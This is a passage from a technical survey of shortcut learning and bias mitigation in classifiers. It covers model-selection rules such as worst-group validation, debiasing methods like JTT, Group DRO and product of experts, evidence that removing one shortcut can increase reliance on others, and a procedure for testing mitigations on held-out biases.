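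On Colored MNIST, where the artifact is strongest, whether IRM looks useful depends on the selection rule. IRM beats ordinary training by half a point with training-domain validation and by ten points with oracle selection.

Leave-one-domain-out validation did worse than validating on the pooled training domains, even though it seems to match the problem best. For ordinary training, Colored MNIST alone accounts for about 2.1 of the 3.4 points lost. The method treats domains as draws from a larger population, and a few domains represent that population poorly.

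The rule is also hard to apply to the language datasets in this literature. Crowd workers wrote all the hypotheses in MNLI, so word overlap probably predicts entailment in every genre, and leaving one genre out would not reveal the shortcut.

### Group labels on the validation set

Selecting models by worst-group validation raised JTT's score on Waterbirds from 62.5% to 86.7%, and this method may not need many labels. When Liu and colleagues cut the validation set of 1,199 images to a tenth, JTT still reached 86.9%, but with a twentieth, about 60 images, it fell to 76.0%. On CelebA, JTT did as well with 993 validation images as with nearly 20,000.

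The CelebA result is surprisingly good. If blond men are as rare in the validation set as in the training set, 993 photographs include about nine of them, and a single photograph changes accuracy on that group by 11 points. Either the settings' accuracies on the group differed by much more than that, or the choice was partly lucky.

*ShakyPrepend* (2026) compares algorithms that learn to predict well for many groups at once, and shows the danger of tuning for the worst group's loss with little data. Such tuning reduced that loss with 26,000 training points per run but was unreliable with 260, where one algorithm ended up with a higher worst-group loss than when tuned for overall loss. The paper therefore recommends tuning for overall loss when validation data are scarce. That advice is reasonable when the two criteria lead to similar models. On CelebA, where tuning for the average lowered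 JTT's worst-group accuracy by 40 points, even a very noisy worst-group score would probably be the better guide.

Group labels cannot help if none of the candidate models is good. *Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports a method with 89.9% average accuracy but 18.5% worst-group accuracy on the test set. The researchers chose its main hyperparameter from 21 values by worst-group accuracy on validation data, but they chose the checkpoint by average loss, which may have removed better candidates before they compared the 21 values.

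This kind of validation is now so common that papers apply it even to methods meant to work without group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) selects the best checkpoint of every method by worst-group accuracy to make the comparison fair. The scores of methods designed to work without group labels are therefore weak evidence of how well they would perform when no such labels are available.

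### When group labels are missing

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, looked for a model-selection rule that needs only class labels. They trained more than 10,000 models with 20 methods on 12 datasets, and compared rules for when to stop training on six of those datasets. The table shows how many points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with an oracle that stops when worst-group accuracy is highest. Worst-class accuracy is the model's lowest accuracy on any class, and balanced accuracy is the unweighted average of its accuracies on each class.

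| Stop at the highest | CelebA | CheXpert (chest X-rays) | CivilComments (toxic comments) | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | Average, six datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-class accuracy | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 1.9 | 15.0 |

Choosing by worst-class accuracy loses less than 2 points on average, and choosing by overall accuracy loses 15. On MetaShift, the choice hardly matters.

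Worst-class accuracy probably works more because it gives weight to rare classes than because it detects shortcuts. Only 15% of the people in CelebA's training set are blond, so overall accuracy gives them little weight. Worst-class accuracy corrects for that, but only about 6% of the blond people are men. A model could misclassify every blond man and still have about 94% accuracy on the blond class. If two classes were equally common and a shortcut failed equally often in both, worst-class accuracy would equal overall accuracy and would not help.

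A good stopping rule also doesn't guarantee that a mitigation works without group labels. When Yang and colleagues used no group labels at any stage, JTT scored 48.3% on CelebA's worst group, compared with 57.6% for ordinary training. Liu and colleagues had reported 81.1% for JTT, but their set-up was different, so the missing labels may not explain the whole drop. DFR, which keeps a trained network's features and retrains only the last layer on balanced data, did much better. It reached 73.7% on CelebA and 89.0% on Waterbirds when the data were balanced by class alone.

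Selecting for accuracy on the worst group or class can reduce precision, the share of a model's predictions of a given class that are correct. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. An X-ray model that misses fewer sick patients in the worst group may therefore raise more false alarms.

### Substitutes built from the training data

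If researchers know the bias, they can find the ordinary validation examples that contradict it. *Investigating Ensemble Methods for Model Robustness Improvement of Text Classifiers* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) splits development data into "easy" and "challenge" parts in this way. For the word-overlap bias in MNLI, the challenge part contains the pairs in which all the hypothesis words occur in the premise but the label is not entailment.

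They used these sets to choose the bias-only model in product of experts. On the overlap challenge set, BERT scored 28.6% without a bias-only model, 38.9% with the usual logistic regression and 45.3% with a tiny BERT. For other biases, bias-only models of other sizes worked best. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the models on the same sets, but HANS is a separate test. HANS accuracy was 70.6% with the best bias-only models combined, 67.1% with logistic regression and 63.1% with ordinary training. If each figure is an average of three runs, as in the paper's other comparisons, the 95% interval for the 3.5-point gain over logistic regression is about 0.8 to 6.2 points. The combined models' accuracy on MNLI was 2.1 points lower than with logistic regression.

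This rule uses no HANS examples but still requires knowing which shortcuts HANS tests. Zhao and colleagues also tried a bias-only model for negation words, which HANS does not test, and it sometimes lowered the HANS score. They acknowledge that the relevant biases are usually unknown in real applications.

Counterexamples can also be scarce. At the rate McCoy and colleagues found in MNLI's training data, a validation set of 9,815 pairs would have about seven counterexamples to the overlap rule. More pairs may count as counterexamples under Zhao and colleagues' definition.

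For images, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification*, first surveyed how earlier studies had selected their models. Of the four methods they list, three came from papers that did not specify a rule. The fourth used a validation set rebalanced to resemble the test set. As a standard, they propose the Align-Conflict score, the harmonic mean of the accuracy $a$ on validation examples that fit the bias and the accuracy $c$ on those that contradict it:

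$$\mathrm{AC} = \frac{2ac}{a+c}$$

The harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on examples that follow the bias and its accuracy on examples that contradict it is low if either accuracy is low. A model with accuracies of 95% and 40% scores 56, while a model with 85% and 70% scores 77. If only 5% of the validation examples contradict the bias, the first model has the higher average accuracy, at 92% compared with 84%.

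When 5% of the training pictures contradicted the bias, choosing models by this score instead of average accuracy raised accuracy on bias-contradicting Waterbirds pictures from 42.8% to 61.1%, averaged over nine methods. With the same share, the gain was 2.9 points on a set of face photographs and 0.2 points on colored digits. The rule requires each validation example to be labeled as fitting or contradicting the bias, so its requirements and assumptions are close to those of worst-group validation.

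Reif and Schwartz (2023), in *Fighting Bias with Bias*, find such examples without a description of the bias. They assume that most examples in a dataset fit its biases and that the exceptions can be identified by how a model represents or learns them. In one version, they group examples by a trained model's internal representations and treat those whose label is unusual for their group as "anti-biased". Two other versions select the examples that a model learns slowly, one using the whole input and the other using only part of it, such as the hypothesis.

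They then remove the anti-biased examples from the training set and test only on the anti-biased part of the test data. With the grouping version of these bias-amplified splits, RoBERTa-large's accuracy on the anti-biased part of MNLI fell from 71.9% to 50.5%, while removing the same number of random examples made no difference. The same model's accuracy on the non-entailed half of HANS fell from 56.5% to 2.9%, so the method had found most of the training examples that keep the model from relying fully on word overlap. Two mitigation methods recovered at most 0.9 points on MNLI. The test puts methods like reweighting at a disadvantage because it removes the examples they are supposed to emphasize.

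Reif and Schwartz propose the splits for evaluation and do not test them as a way to select models. Researchers could keep the full training set and choose the model that performs best on anti-biased validation examples. This would not require a list of biases. However, an example can also look unusual because its label is wrong, and selecting on such examples would favor models that reproduce annotation errors.

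### Changing the tuning distribution on purpose

Instead of defending one tuning distribution, researchers can try several and see whether a method depends on the choice. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2021), in *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques*, do this with a weighted accuracy. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the training data and the model's accuracy on it is $\mathrm{Acc}_g$, then

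$$\mathrm{Acc}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}\,\mathrm{Acc}_g}{\sum_g p_g^{\alpha}}$$

When $\alpha$ is 1, each group counts in proportion to its share of the training data, which gives ordinary in-distribution accuracy. When $\alpha$ is 0, all groups count equally. When it is −1, each group's weight is inversely proportional to its share, so the rarest group counts most. Values above 1 exaggerate the training bias.

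Suppose the shortcut works for 90% of the training data and fails for the other 10%. The table shows the weighted accuracy of three imaginary models.

| Model | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | $\alpha = -1$ | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 40 | 45.8 | 69.0 | 92.2 | 97.3 |
| B | 90 | 75 | 76.5 | 82.5 | 88.5 | 89.8 |
| C | 60 | 90 | 87.0 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 60.4 |

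With two groups, an $\alpha$ of −1 swaps their shares, so model B's score is 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 75 = 76.5. In-distribution validation would select A, which relies heavily on the shortcut. B scores highest for any $\alpha$ between about −0.3 and 0.7. Below about −0.3, the rule selects C, which does badly on most of the training data.

Groups in real datasets can differ much more in size. Based on CelebA's group sizes, the weight of blond men is about 91% when $\alpha$ is −1, 25% when it is 0, 0.9% when it is 1 and 0.02% when it is 2.

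Shrestha and colleagues trained each of eight methods on CelebA with nine settings, combining three learning rates with three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. For each method and each of seven values of $\alpha$ from −1 to 2, they picked the setting with the highest weighted accuracy on the validation set. They chose from the same nine trained models each time, so only the selection rule could change a method's result.

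Accuracy on blond men varied widely with $\alpha$ for most methods, while the average over the other three groups was steadier. Three methods were the most sensitive:

- group upweighting, which gives examples from small groups more weight
- Group DRO, which concentrates on the group with the highest loss
- RUBi, which uses a bias-only model

All three had gained about 7 or 8 points over ordinary training when the researchers tuned for equally weighted groups. The two least sensitive methods, an adversarial method called Learning Not to Learn and a version of IRM, did no better than ordinary training. Bad tuning does little harm to a method that hardly changes the model, so low sensitivity is useful only if the method also improves on ordinary training.

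The researchers trained each CelebA model only once, so seed variance may account for part of these differences.

### Why some outside information is unavoidable

No selection rule can succeed on in-distribution data alone if two features predict the label equally well. In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2022) give the example of training photographs where every bird appears against a blue sky. A bird classifier and a sky classifier would fit the labels equally well. More photographs of the same kind would not help, because they contain no information about which classifier people want.

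They demonstrated this with collages of four small images: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing, and a vehicle. All four parts predict the label in training. Each of four test sets keeps one part predictive and randomizes the others. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives the accuracy of the best of 32 models on each test set.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
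|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 32 seeds | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| With a penalty for similar models | 95.6 | 81.8 | 69.2 | 61.1 |
| Only this part predictive in training | 99.7 | 89.7 | 77.4 | 68.7 |

All 32 ordinary models used only the digit, the easiest part, so changing the seed produced no useful alternatives to select from. The penalty pushes the models to respond to different features, and some learned the harder parts. But identifying the model that uses the clothing requires data in which the clothing predicts the label and the digit does not. The scores in the middle row come from models selected on the test sets. Luck explains little of these scores, since the best of the 32 ordinary models scored at most 1.2 points above guessing.

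Shortcuts are usually imperfect, so in-distribution data contain some evidence against them, but it is weak. JTT raised accuracy on CelebA's blond men from 47% to 81%, which by itself adds only 0.3 points to average accuracy, and a small loss on everyone else cancels that gain. JTT's average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 88.0%, so in-distribution validation would have rejected the model that did better on blond men.

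In-distribution accuracy is a better guide to other choices. In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's experiments, a larger network scored 3.7 points higher on unseen domains, and they suggest that better in-distribution performance is a main reason for better performance on other distributions. Researchers can therefore use held-out training data to choose between a weak network and a strong one, even when they cannot use it to decide how strongly to discourage a shortcut.

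### Declaring and counting the information

Using outside information is not a flaw in itself if it is unavoidable. Teney and colleagues argue that researchers can supply it when they select a model, for example as a small out-of-distribution validation set, instead of attaching it to every training example. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard a method without a selection rule as incomplete. They also ask researchers to label oracle results as such and to state how they limited access to the test domain.

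Counting the labels makes comparisons easier to judge, so the next table gives the total number of group labels used for training and validation in Liu and colleagues' results on Waterbirds.

| Method | Examples with group labels | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| JTT, tuned for average accuracy | 0 | 62.5 |
| JTT | About 60 | 76.0 |
| JTT | 119 | 86.9 |
| JTT | 1,199 | 86.7 |
| Ordinary training | 1,199 | 72.6 |
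| Group DRO | 5,994 | 91.4 |

JTT gets most of the benefit of full labeling with 2% of the labels, but it has no demonstrated advantage over ordinary training when there are no labels. As with HANS, another baseline would be to train on the 119 labeled pictures.

A count of the outside information a method uses has to cover every stage, including model selection. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports 89.8% on Waterbirds with about 60 "reference" examples, which guide the reweighting of the training data. The method also uses group labels for model selection, which a full count would include. The paper describes another version that selects by average validation accuracy, without group labels. It suggests that this version works well when the validation data are representative of the test data, in which case the validation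 set itself is the outside information.

Counting labels also ignores the need to know which groups to label. Software can try to guess the groups, but *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found that this can fail completely. On an image dataset called Follicles, validation scores did not reliably predict test scores even with true labels for the spurious feature. With labels estimated by a tool called SpRAy, validation scores no longer predicted test scores at all, and selection was about as good as picking a model at random. The researchers think the tool may have found a different spurious correlation from the one they were testing.

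## Does removing one bias increase reliance on others?

Most of the mitigations and selection rules so far target a known bias. Datasets usually contain other biases, and a challenge set for the targeted one cannot show whether a model has switched to another. Researchers can check for this by adding artifacts to a dataset themselves, because they then know what else the model could be using.

### A targeted bias and a hidden one

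Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, built six two-label datasets this way. Three contain pairs of ten-number sequences. The label depends on which sequence starts with the larger number in Greater Number, on which has the larger sum over its first five numbers in Sum Numbers, and on whether either of those sums is divisible by 7, 11 or 13 in Factorization. The other three contain sentence pairs. One requires a model to recognize synonyms and antonyms, another to reason with "and" and "or", and the third to use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to.

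Each dataset contains two planted cues. In the number tasks, the first cue, $w_1$, is an extra 1 in examples of one class and an extra 2 in examples of the other. The second cue, $w_2$, is a match between the two sequences, in the last position for one class and in the second-to-last position for the other. The sentence tasks instead use a word that indicates the class and a matching phrase. The researchers trained BERT with reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularization. They always targeted $w_1$, while $w_2$ represented an unknown bias. All results are averages over five seeds.

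They measure reliance on a cue by its bias probability $B$, the share of test examples containing the cue on which the model gives the label that went with it in training. In the test data the cue is unrelated to the correct label, so a model that ignores it scores 0.5 and a model that always follows it scores 1. Let $a$ be the model's accuracy where the cue agrees with the correct label and $c$ its accuracy where the cue contradicts it. If both cases are equally common,

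$$B = \frac{a + (1 - c)}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a - c = 2B - 1$$

A bias probability of 0.6 therefore means a 20-point gap in accuracy. The table applies this to Sum Numbers.

| Sum Numbers | Ordinary training | Reweighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bias probability, targeted cue | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy gap, targeted cue | 96 points | 0 points |
| Bias probability, hidden cue | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy gap, hidden cue | 21 points | 81 points |
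| Accuracy without either cue | 83.0% | 80.1% |

A study that reported only the targeted cue would show a 96-point gap disappearing and would claim complete success. But the gap for the hidden cue almost quadrupled, and the model became slightly worse at comparing sums. In-distribution accuracy would not have revealed the problem, because the hidden cue still points to the right answer in that data.

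The next table gives the bias probability of the hidden cue for all six tasks. The first column of figures shows how well ordinary BERT does when neither cue is present.

| Task | Ordinary accuracy without cues (%) | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product of experts | Confidence regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Number | 94.5 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Sum Numbers | 83.0 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
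| Factorization | 49.9 | 0.69 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Synonyms and antonyms | 67.6 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "And" and "or" | 100.0 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| Pronouns | 50.2 | 0.73 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

Reweighting and product of experts consistently increased reliance on the hidden cue, although product of experts increased it by only 0.02 on Sum Numbers. Confidence regularization lowered this reliance in three of the six tasks, contrary to Ravichander and colleagues' statement that mitigation consistently increases it. It also removed the targeted cue least thoroughly, leaving that cue with a bias probability of 0.68 on the pronoun task.

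The shift was most complete on Factorization and pronouns, where BERT performed at chance without the cues. Once reweighting had made the first cue uninformative, the second was the only useful pattern left.

The researchers repeated the experiment without the second cue, so that a mitigation could remove every shortcut they had planted. The only clear success was on Greater Number, where reweighting and product of experts raised accuracy on cue-free data from 86.7% to about 95%. Accuracy stayed near chance on Factorization and pronouns and fell on the other three tasks, by as much as 15 points for product of experts on Sum Numbers. Confidence regularization lowered accuracy on all six tasks. Removing a shortcut seems to help when the model can learn the task and the shortcut interferes with that learning, but it does not give the model an ability it lacks.

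These datasets are simpler than real ones, which could make the problem look larger or smaller than it is. Each version of a cue appears only in examples of one class, which makes it easier for a model to exploit than most real artifacts. The labels contain no errors, which may understate the problem, because when the researchers added wrong labels to the synonym task, models trained with reweighting or product of experts relied even more on the hidden cue. Real datasets also contain more than two biases. DeBERTa-large, a newer and larger model than BERT, behaved much like BERT on the three sentence tasks.

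### How a shortcut can gain influence without getting stronger

The rise from 0.61 to 0.90 does not prove that reweighting made BERT learn the hidden cue more strongly. In the ordinary model, the targeted cue determined the prediction for nearly every example it appeared in, so the hidden cue had little effect. Removing the targeted cue could expose an existing reliance on the hidden one.

*Peel, Don't Whack* works this out for a linear model. The task itself contributes a strength $s_c$ to the correct answer, and each shortcut $j$ that the mitigation has not removed contributes a strength $s_j$, for the correct answer if the shortcut agrees with it and against it otherwise. The model is right when the total is above zero:

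$$M = s_c + \sum_{j\ \text{agrees}} s_j - \sum_{j\ \text{misleads}} s_j$$

Suppose the task has a strength of 1, shortcut A has 4 and shortcut B has 2. A mitigation then removes A completely and leaves B unchanged.

| Examples | Total before | Total after removing A |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts agree | 7 (right) | 3 (right) |
| Only A misleads | −1 (wrong) | 3 (right) |
| Only B misleads | 3 (right) | −1 (wrong) |
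| Both mislead | −5 (wrong) | −1 (wrong) |

When A is removed, accuracy on a challenge set for A with B intact rises from zero to 100%. Accuracy on the matching set for B falls from 100% to zero because A no longer overrides B there, even though the strength of B has not changed.

The last row shows why worst-group accuracy, the usual measure, can miss this. In the linear model, removing a shortcut never lowers worst-group accuracy, because every remaining shortcut misleads in the worst group and removing any of them can only help. Accuracy drops instead in groups where the model was doing well.

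The same paper tested the prediction on photographs. It added a watermark to pictures like those in Waterbirds, so that background and watermark both predicted the type of bird. Training on pictures with randomly swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark predicted the wrong type. Randomizing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background predicted the wrong type. Randomizing both raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. These are averages over five seeds, and the drops are many times larger than their error bars.

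The losses were much larger in a test with eight planted shortcuts in pictures of cats and dogs. After a mitigation removed four of the shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on groups where only the remaining four were misleading, and no such group improved significantly. A milder mitigation may do less harm, since only 35% of the predicted drops occurred in simulations that edited just half of the training examples. The theory describes training on edited examples, so it doesn't directly cover reweighting or product of experts.

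### Two shortcuts in pictures of cars

Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) named this pattern in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, after the arcade game in which hitting one mole makes another pop up. They created UrbanCars, a set of pictures for testing whether a model can tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each picture also has a city or country background and a city or country object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. The background and the object each match the type of car in 95% of the training pictures, independently of each other, so only one picture in 400 has both a misleading background and a misleading object.

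The rare pictures in which both shortcuts mislead form the worst group, so worst-group accuracy doesn't measure how well a model performs when only one shortcut misleads. Li and colleagues instead report three gaps, each the difference between in-distribution accuracy and accuracy on pictures with an unusual background, an unusual object, or both. They found that many existing mitigations reduced reliance on one shortcut but increased reliance on another.

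*Peel, Don't Whack* reports an example with JTT, the method that trains a second model on the first one's mistakes. On UrbanCars, JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 20.0% to 71.2% and closed the background gap, but widened the object gap to 16.4 points. Worst-group accuracy, the standard measure, captures the 51-point improvement but not the wider object gap.

UrbanCars is artificial too, and *MiMu* (2025) points out that the dataset's shortcuts always have the same position and size, unlike real ones. Li and colleagues also studied a shortcut they discovered in ImageNet. Many training pictures of cartons carry a Chinese watermark, and models have learned to associate watermarks with cartons. Adding a transparent watermark to every validation picture lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points.

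Training the same network on pictures with altered textures, to reduce its texture bias, made it less reliant on watermarks by one measure and more reliant by the other. The overall drop in accuracy shrank from 26.7 to 17.3 points, but the network also started from a lower accuracy, 60.1%. The rise in carton accuracy grew from 40 to 52 points, but ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so that 12-point difference is six pictures.

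### Seven biases at once

Shrestha and colleagues, whose study also varied the tuning distribution, built a harder test called Biased MNIST. Each picture is a three-by-three grid with a handwritten digit in one cell. Seven features are correlated with the digit: its color, its position, the background color, the type and color of a texture, and the shape and color of distracting objects in the other cells. Each feature takes the value associated with the digit 70% of the time in the training set and 10% of the time, which is chance, in the test set.

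Five of the mitigations require labels for the bias they target. The researchers labeled one of the seven features and hid the other six, then repeated this for each feature. For every feature, they measured the gap in accuracy between majority examples, where the feature has its usual value, and minority examples, where it does not. Group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi had small gaps for the labeled feature and large ones for the hidden features. Learning Not to Learn and IRM had similar gaps for labeled and hidden features.

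The comparison shows that a mitigation for one bias doesn't carry over to the rest. It is weaker evidence that reliance on the rest increased, because testing that means comparing their gaps with those in an ordinary model, not with the gap for the labeled feature. Overall accuracy gives a more direct warning. The table shows accuracy in percent, with all groups weighted equally. The GQA column averages accuracy on common and rare answers in a set of questions about pictures.

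| Method | Needs bias labels | CelebA | Biased MNIST | GQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 80.3 | 42.0 | 44.8 |
| Group upweighting | Yes | 87.4 | 30.1 | 30.0 |
| Group DRO | Yes | 88.5 | 27.2 | 26.4 |
| RUBi | Yes | 87.2 | 38.9 | 24.1 |
| Learning Not to Learn | Yes | 79.2 | 40.6 | 28.6 |
| IRM | Yes | 79.8 | 38.7 | 39.3 |
| Learning from Failure | No | 77.8 | 56.6 | 45.1 |
| Spectral decoupling | No | 88.6 | 41.3 | 46.9 |

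Group upweighting, Group DRO and RUBi beat ordinary training on CelebA, where the researchers consider a single bias, but fall below it on Biased MNIST, in Group DRO's case by almost 15 points. Only Learning from Failure clearly beats ordinary training on Biased MNIST, and it does worse on CelebA. The Biased MNIST figures are averages over three seeds, but the CelebA and GQA figures come from single runs.

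Hidden biases cannot fully explain these losses. When the researchers labeled more of the features, up to all seven, every method that uses labels still scored below ordinary training, and Group DRO, RUBi and IRM got worse as they received more labels. Seven features with ten values each make at least ten million groups, nearly all of them empty, so methods that balance groups have little data per group. IRM also did worse with more groups on GQA. It scored 47.2% with labels for two groups, common and rare answers, but 33.8% with labels for 133,328 narrower groups. Ordinary training scored 44.8%.

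### Several biases in language inference

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, checked for such side effects in MNLI. They trained BERT with mitigations for three biases: word overlap, clues in the hypothesis alone, and sentence length. They tested each model on challenge sets for the bias it targeted and for the other biases. The table shows accuracy in percent for the versions that use reweighting. The last two columns show attempts to mitigate all three biases together.

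| Test | Ordinary | Overlap | Hypothesis only | Length | Weights multiplied | Three models combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HANS (word overlap) | 63.8 | 69.2 | 65.7 | 56.9 | 54.6 | 72.5 |
| Misleading hypothesis patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 74.7 | 75.2 | 71.7 | 73.9 |
| Length mismatch | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.6 | 82.6 | 82.6 | 83.1 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 80.3 | 84.0 | 84.5 |

The mitigation for word overlap raises the HANS score by 5.4 points but lowers the score on misleading hypothesis patterns by 3.3. The mitigation for length raises the score on its own test by 0.4 points but lowers the HANS score by 6.9. The scores are reported without standard deviations, and the set of hypothesis patterns has only about 370 examples, so the 3.3-point loss is a difference of about a dozen answers. The 6.9-point loss is harder to attribute to chance, given how much BERT's HANS scores usually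 vary between seeds.

Multiplying the weights from the three bias-only models gave the worst HANS score in the table, 9 points below ordinary training, even though one of the weights targeted word overlap. If all three models give the correct label a probability of 0.7, the example keeps only 2.7% of its weight, so multiplying the weights discards much of the training data.

Combining the predictions of the three separately trained models worked better. It reached 72.5% on HANS and did at least as well as ordinary training on all four tests shown. But combining models usually improves accuracy whether or not they are debiased, so a fair baseline would combine three ordinarily trained models.

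### Social bias in language models

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (Chand, Baca and Ferrara, 2025) examines the same question in newer language models, but for social stereotypes, which are not dataset artifacts in the sense used here. The researchers applied four mitigations to ten models with between one and seven billion parameters. None required retraining the whole model. One, for example, added instructions to the prompt, and another removed a direction associated with the bias from the model's internal activity. Each mitigation targeted stereotypes about gender, profession, race or religion, and the researchers then tested for all four kinds of stereotype.

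Their main score comes from StereoSet, a benchmark that offers a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation of a sentence. If $L$ is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers a related continuation to the unrelated one, and $S$ is the percentage in which it prefers the stereotype to the anti-stereotype, the score is

$$\text{ICAT} = L \times \frac{\min(S,\,100 - S)}{50}$$

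The targeted score improved significantly in 20.6% of the 160 experiments. Scores for the other categories got significantly worse in 31.5% of the 480 cases.

This is good evidence of side effects but weaker evidence of bias substitution, because the score also falls when a model becomes less coherent. A model with $L$ at 90 and $S$ at 60 scores 72. If $L$ drops to 80 and the model's preference for stereotypes stays the same, it scores 64. Chand and colleagues also plot the change in $S$ alone, and that plot shows a dense cluster of experiments that reduced the targeted stereotypes and increased others. The benchmark has only 78 examples about religion, the category with the largest side effects, so two or three answers can move $S$ by several points.

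### Bias that remains inside the model

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) examines a model's internal representations, whereas the studies above examine its answers. Mendelson and Belinkov trained a probe, a simple classifier whose only input is BERT's representation of a sentence pair, to predict whether all the hypothesis words occur in the premise. They report the probe's compression, which is the number of bits needed to transmit these yes/no labels without the representation, divided by the number needed with it. A higher value means the information is easier to extract from the representation.

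| BERT trained on MNLI | Compression | Accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap examples in HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.2 ± 0.2 | 38.9 ± 18.8 |
| Product of experts, small bias-only model | 3.6 | 63.5 ± 5.5 |
| Confidence regularization | 4.6 ± 0.5 | 53.2 ± 14.2 |
| Debiased focal loss, small bias-only model | 4.8 ± 0.3 | 75.3 ± 4.8 |

Word overlap was easier to extract from all eight mitigated models trained on MNLI than from a model trained the ordinary way. Strengthening debiased focal loss made it even easier to extract. On SNLI, word overlap was harder to extract from two of the seven mitigated models than from the ordinary model.

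The researchers also claim that the better a mitigation works, the more accessible the bias becomes. The correlation between the two was positive in six of seven comparisons and negative for negation words in MNLI. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and with so few, none would be significant at the 5% level on its own. The comparison with ordinary training is more reliable.

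Ravichander and colleagues argue that a probe finds information a model contains, which the model may not use for its answers. The probing results therefore don't establish that the mitigations hid the bias without removing it. A model might even need to represent word overlap to handle overlapping sentences more carefully, and the most accurate model in the table is also the one from which overlap is easiest to extract. Mendelson and Belinkov say that greater extractability is not necessarily bad. Their result does mean that these models can't be described as free of the bias, and that later fine-tuning could lead them to use the information again. To learn whether a model relies on a bias, researchers still have to change the cue and see whether its answers change.

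### Testing on held-out biases

Researchers can look for side effects systematically by treating biases the way they treat data, and keeping some for testing. A held-out bias is one that played no part in designing or tuning the mitigation. The procedure has four steps:

1. List the known biases in the dataset and build a test for each, with examples where the cue agrees with the correct label and examples where it contradicts it.
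2. Choose some of the biases for designing the mitigation and selecting hyperparameters, and leave the others alone until the end.
3. Train ordinary and mitigated models with several seeds each, and run the same models on every test.
4. Report the results for each bias separately.

For bias $j$, the quantity of interest is the change in the accuracy gap:

$$\Delta_j = (a_j - c_j)_{\text{mitigated}} - (a_j - c_j)_{\text{ordinary}}$$

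A successful mitigation has a negative value for the targeted bias and values near or below zero for the held-out biases. For reweighting on Sum Numbers, the values are −96 points for the targeted cue and +60 for the hidden one.

Papers should report both accuracies alongside the gap, since the gap can shrink because a model gets worse. If accuracy falls from 95% to 80% on examples where the cue agrees with the label and from 60% to 58% where it misleads, the gap narrows by 13 points even though the model is worse on both.

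Testing more held-out biases also raises the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent biases and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one is about 40%, so researchers need a stricter threshold or a fresh set of runs to confirm a surprising result.

McCoy and colleagues ran an early version of this test when they added most of the HANS sentence types to BERT's training data and tested it on the rest. BERT did well on withheld sentences that begin with an adverb, where it has to distinguish "certainly" from "probably", but on the withheld passives it seems to have picked up a new shortcut. A test with only non-entailed passives would not have revealed this, which is why step 1 includes both entailed and non-entailed examples.

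They also tested BERT on another group's dataset of comparisons, with sentences saying that one animal is or is not nastier than another. These sentences use different words from those in HANS and a construction that HANS does not contain. Adding the HANS-like examples improved accuracy dramatically on short sentences and modestly on long ones. This result is better evidence than the results on withheld sentence types, but all of these tests concern word overlap in some form. A test of reliance on negation words or sentence length would have been less closely related to HANS.

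The Biased MNIST experiments follow the procedure more fully because they use each of the seven features in turn as the targeted bias. This stops researchers from holding out only the biases that happen to give good results.

They also show that a small gap can be uninformative. The gap for digit position was only 2 to 9 points, whether or not the researchers had labeled it. They suspected that their network could not use position at all, and when they added layers that could, the gap rose to between 11 and 26 points. A held-out bias is therefore a useful test only if the model can exploit it, which is easiest to establish by finding a clear gap after ordinary training.

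Even that check can fail when several shortcuts point to the same answer. In the experiment with eight shortcuts in *Peel, Don't Whack*, changing one at a time rarely changed a prediction, because the other seven still pointed to the original answer. A search based on changed predictions found no shortcuts in three of five seeds, while one based on changes in the model's confidence found all eight. The paper recommends reporting every combination of misleading shortcuts, but seven yes/no shortcuts have 128 combinations. Testing each of the seven alone and in pairs takes 28 tests and would catch many interactions.

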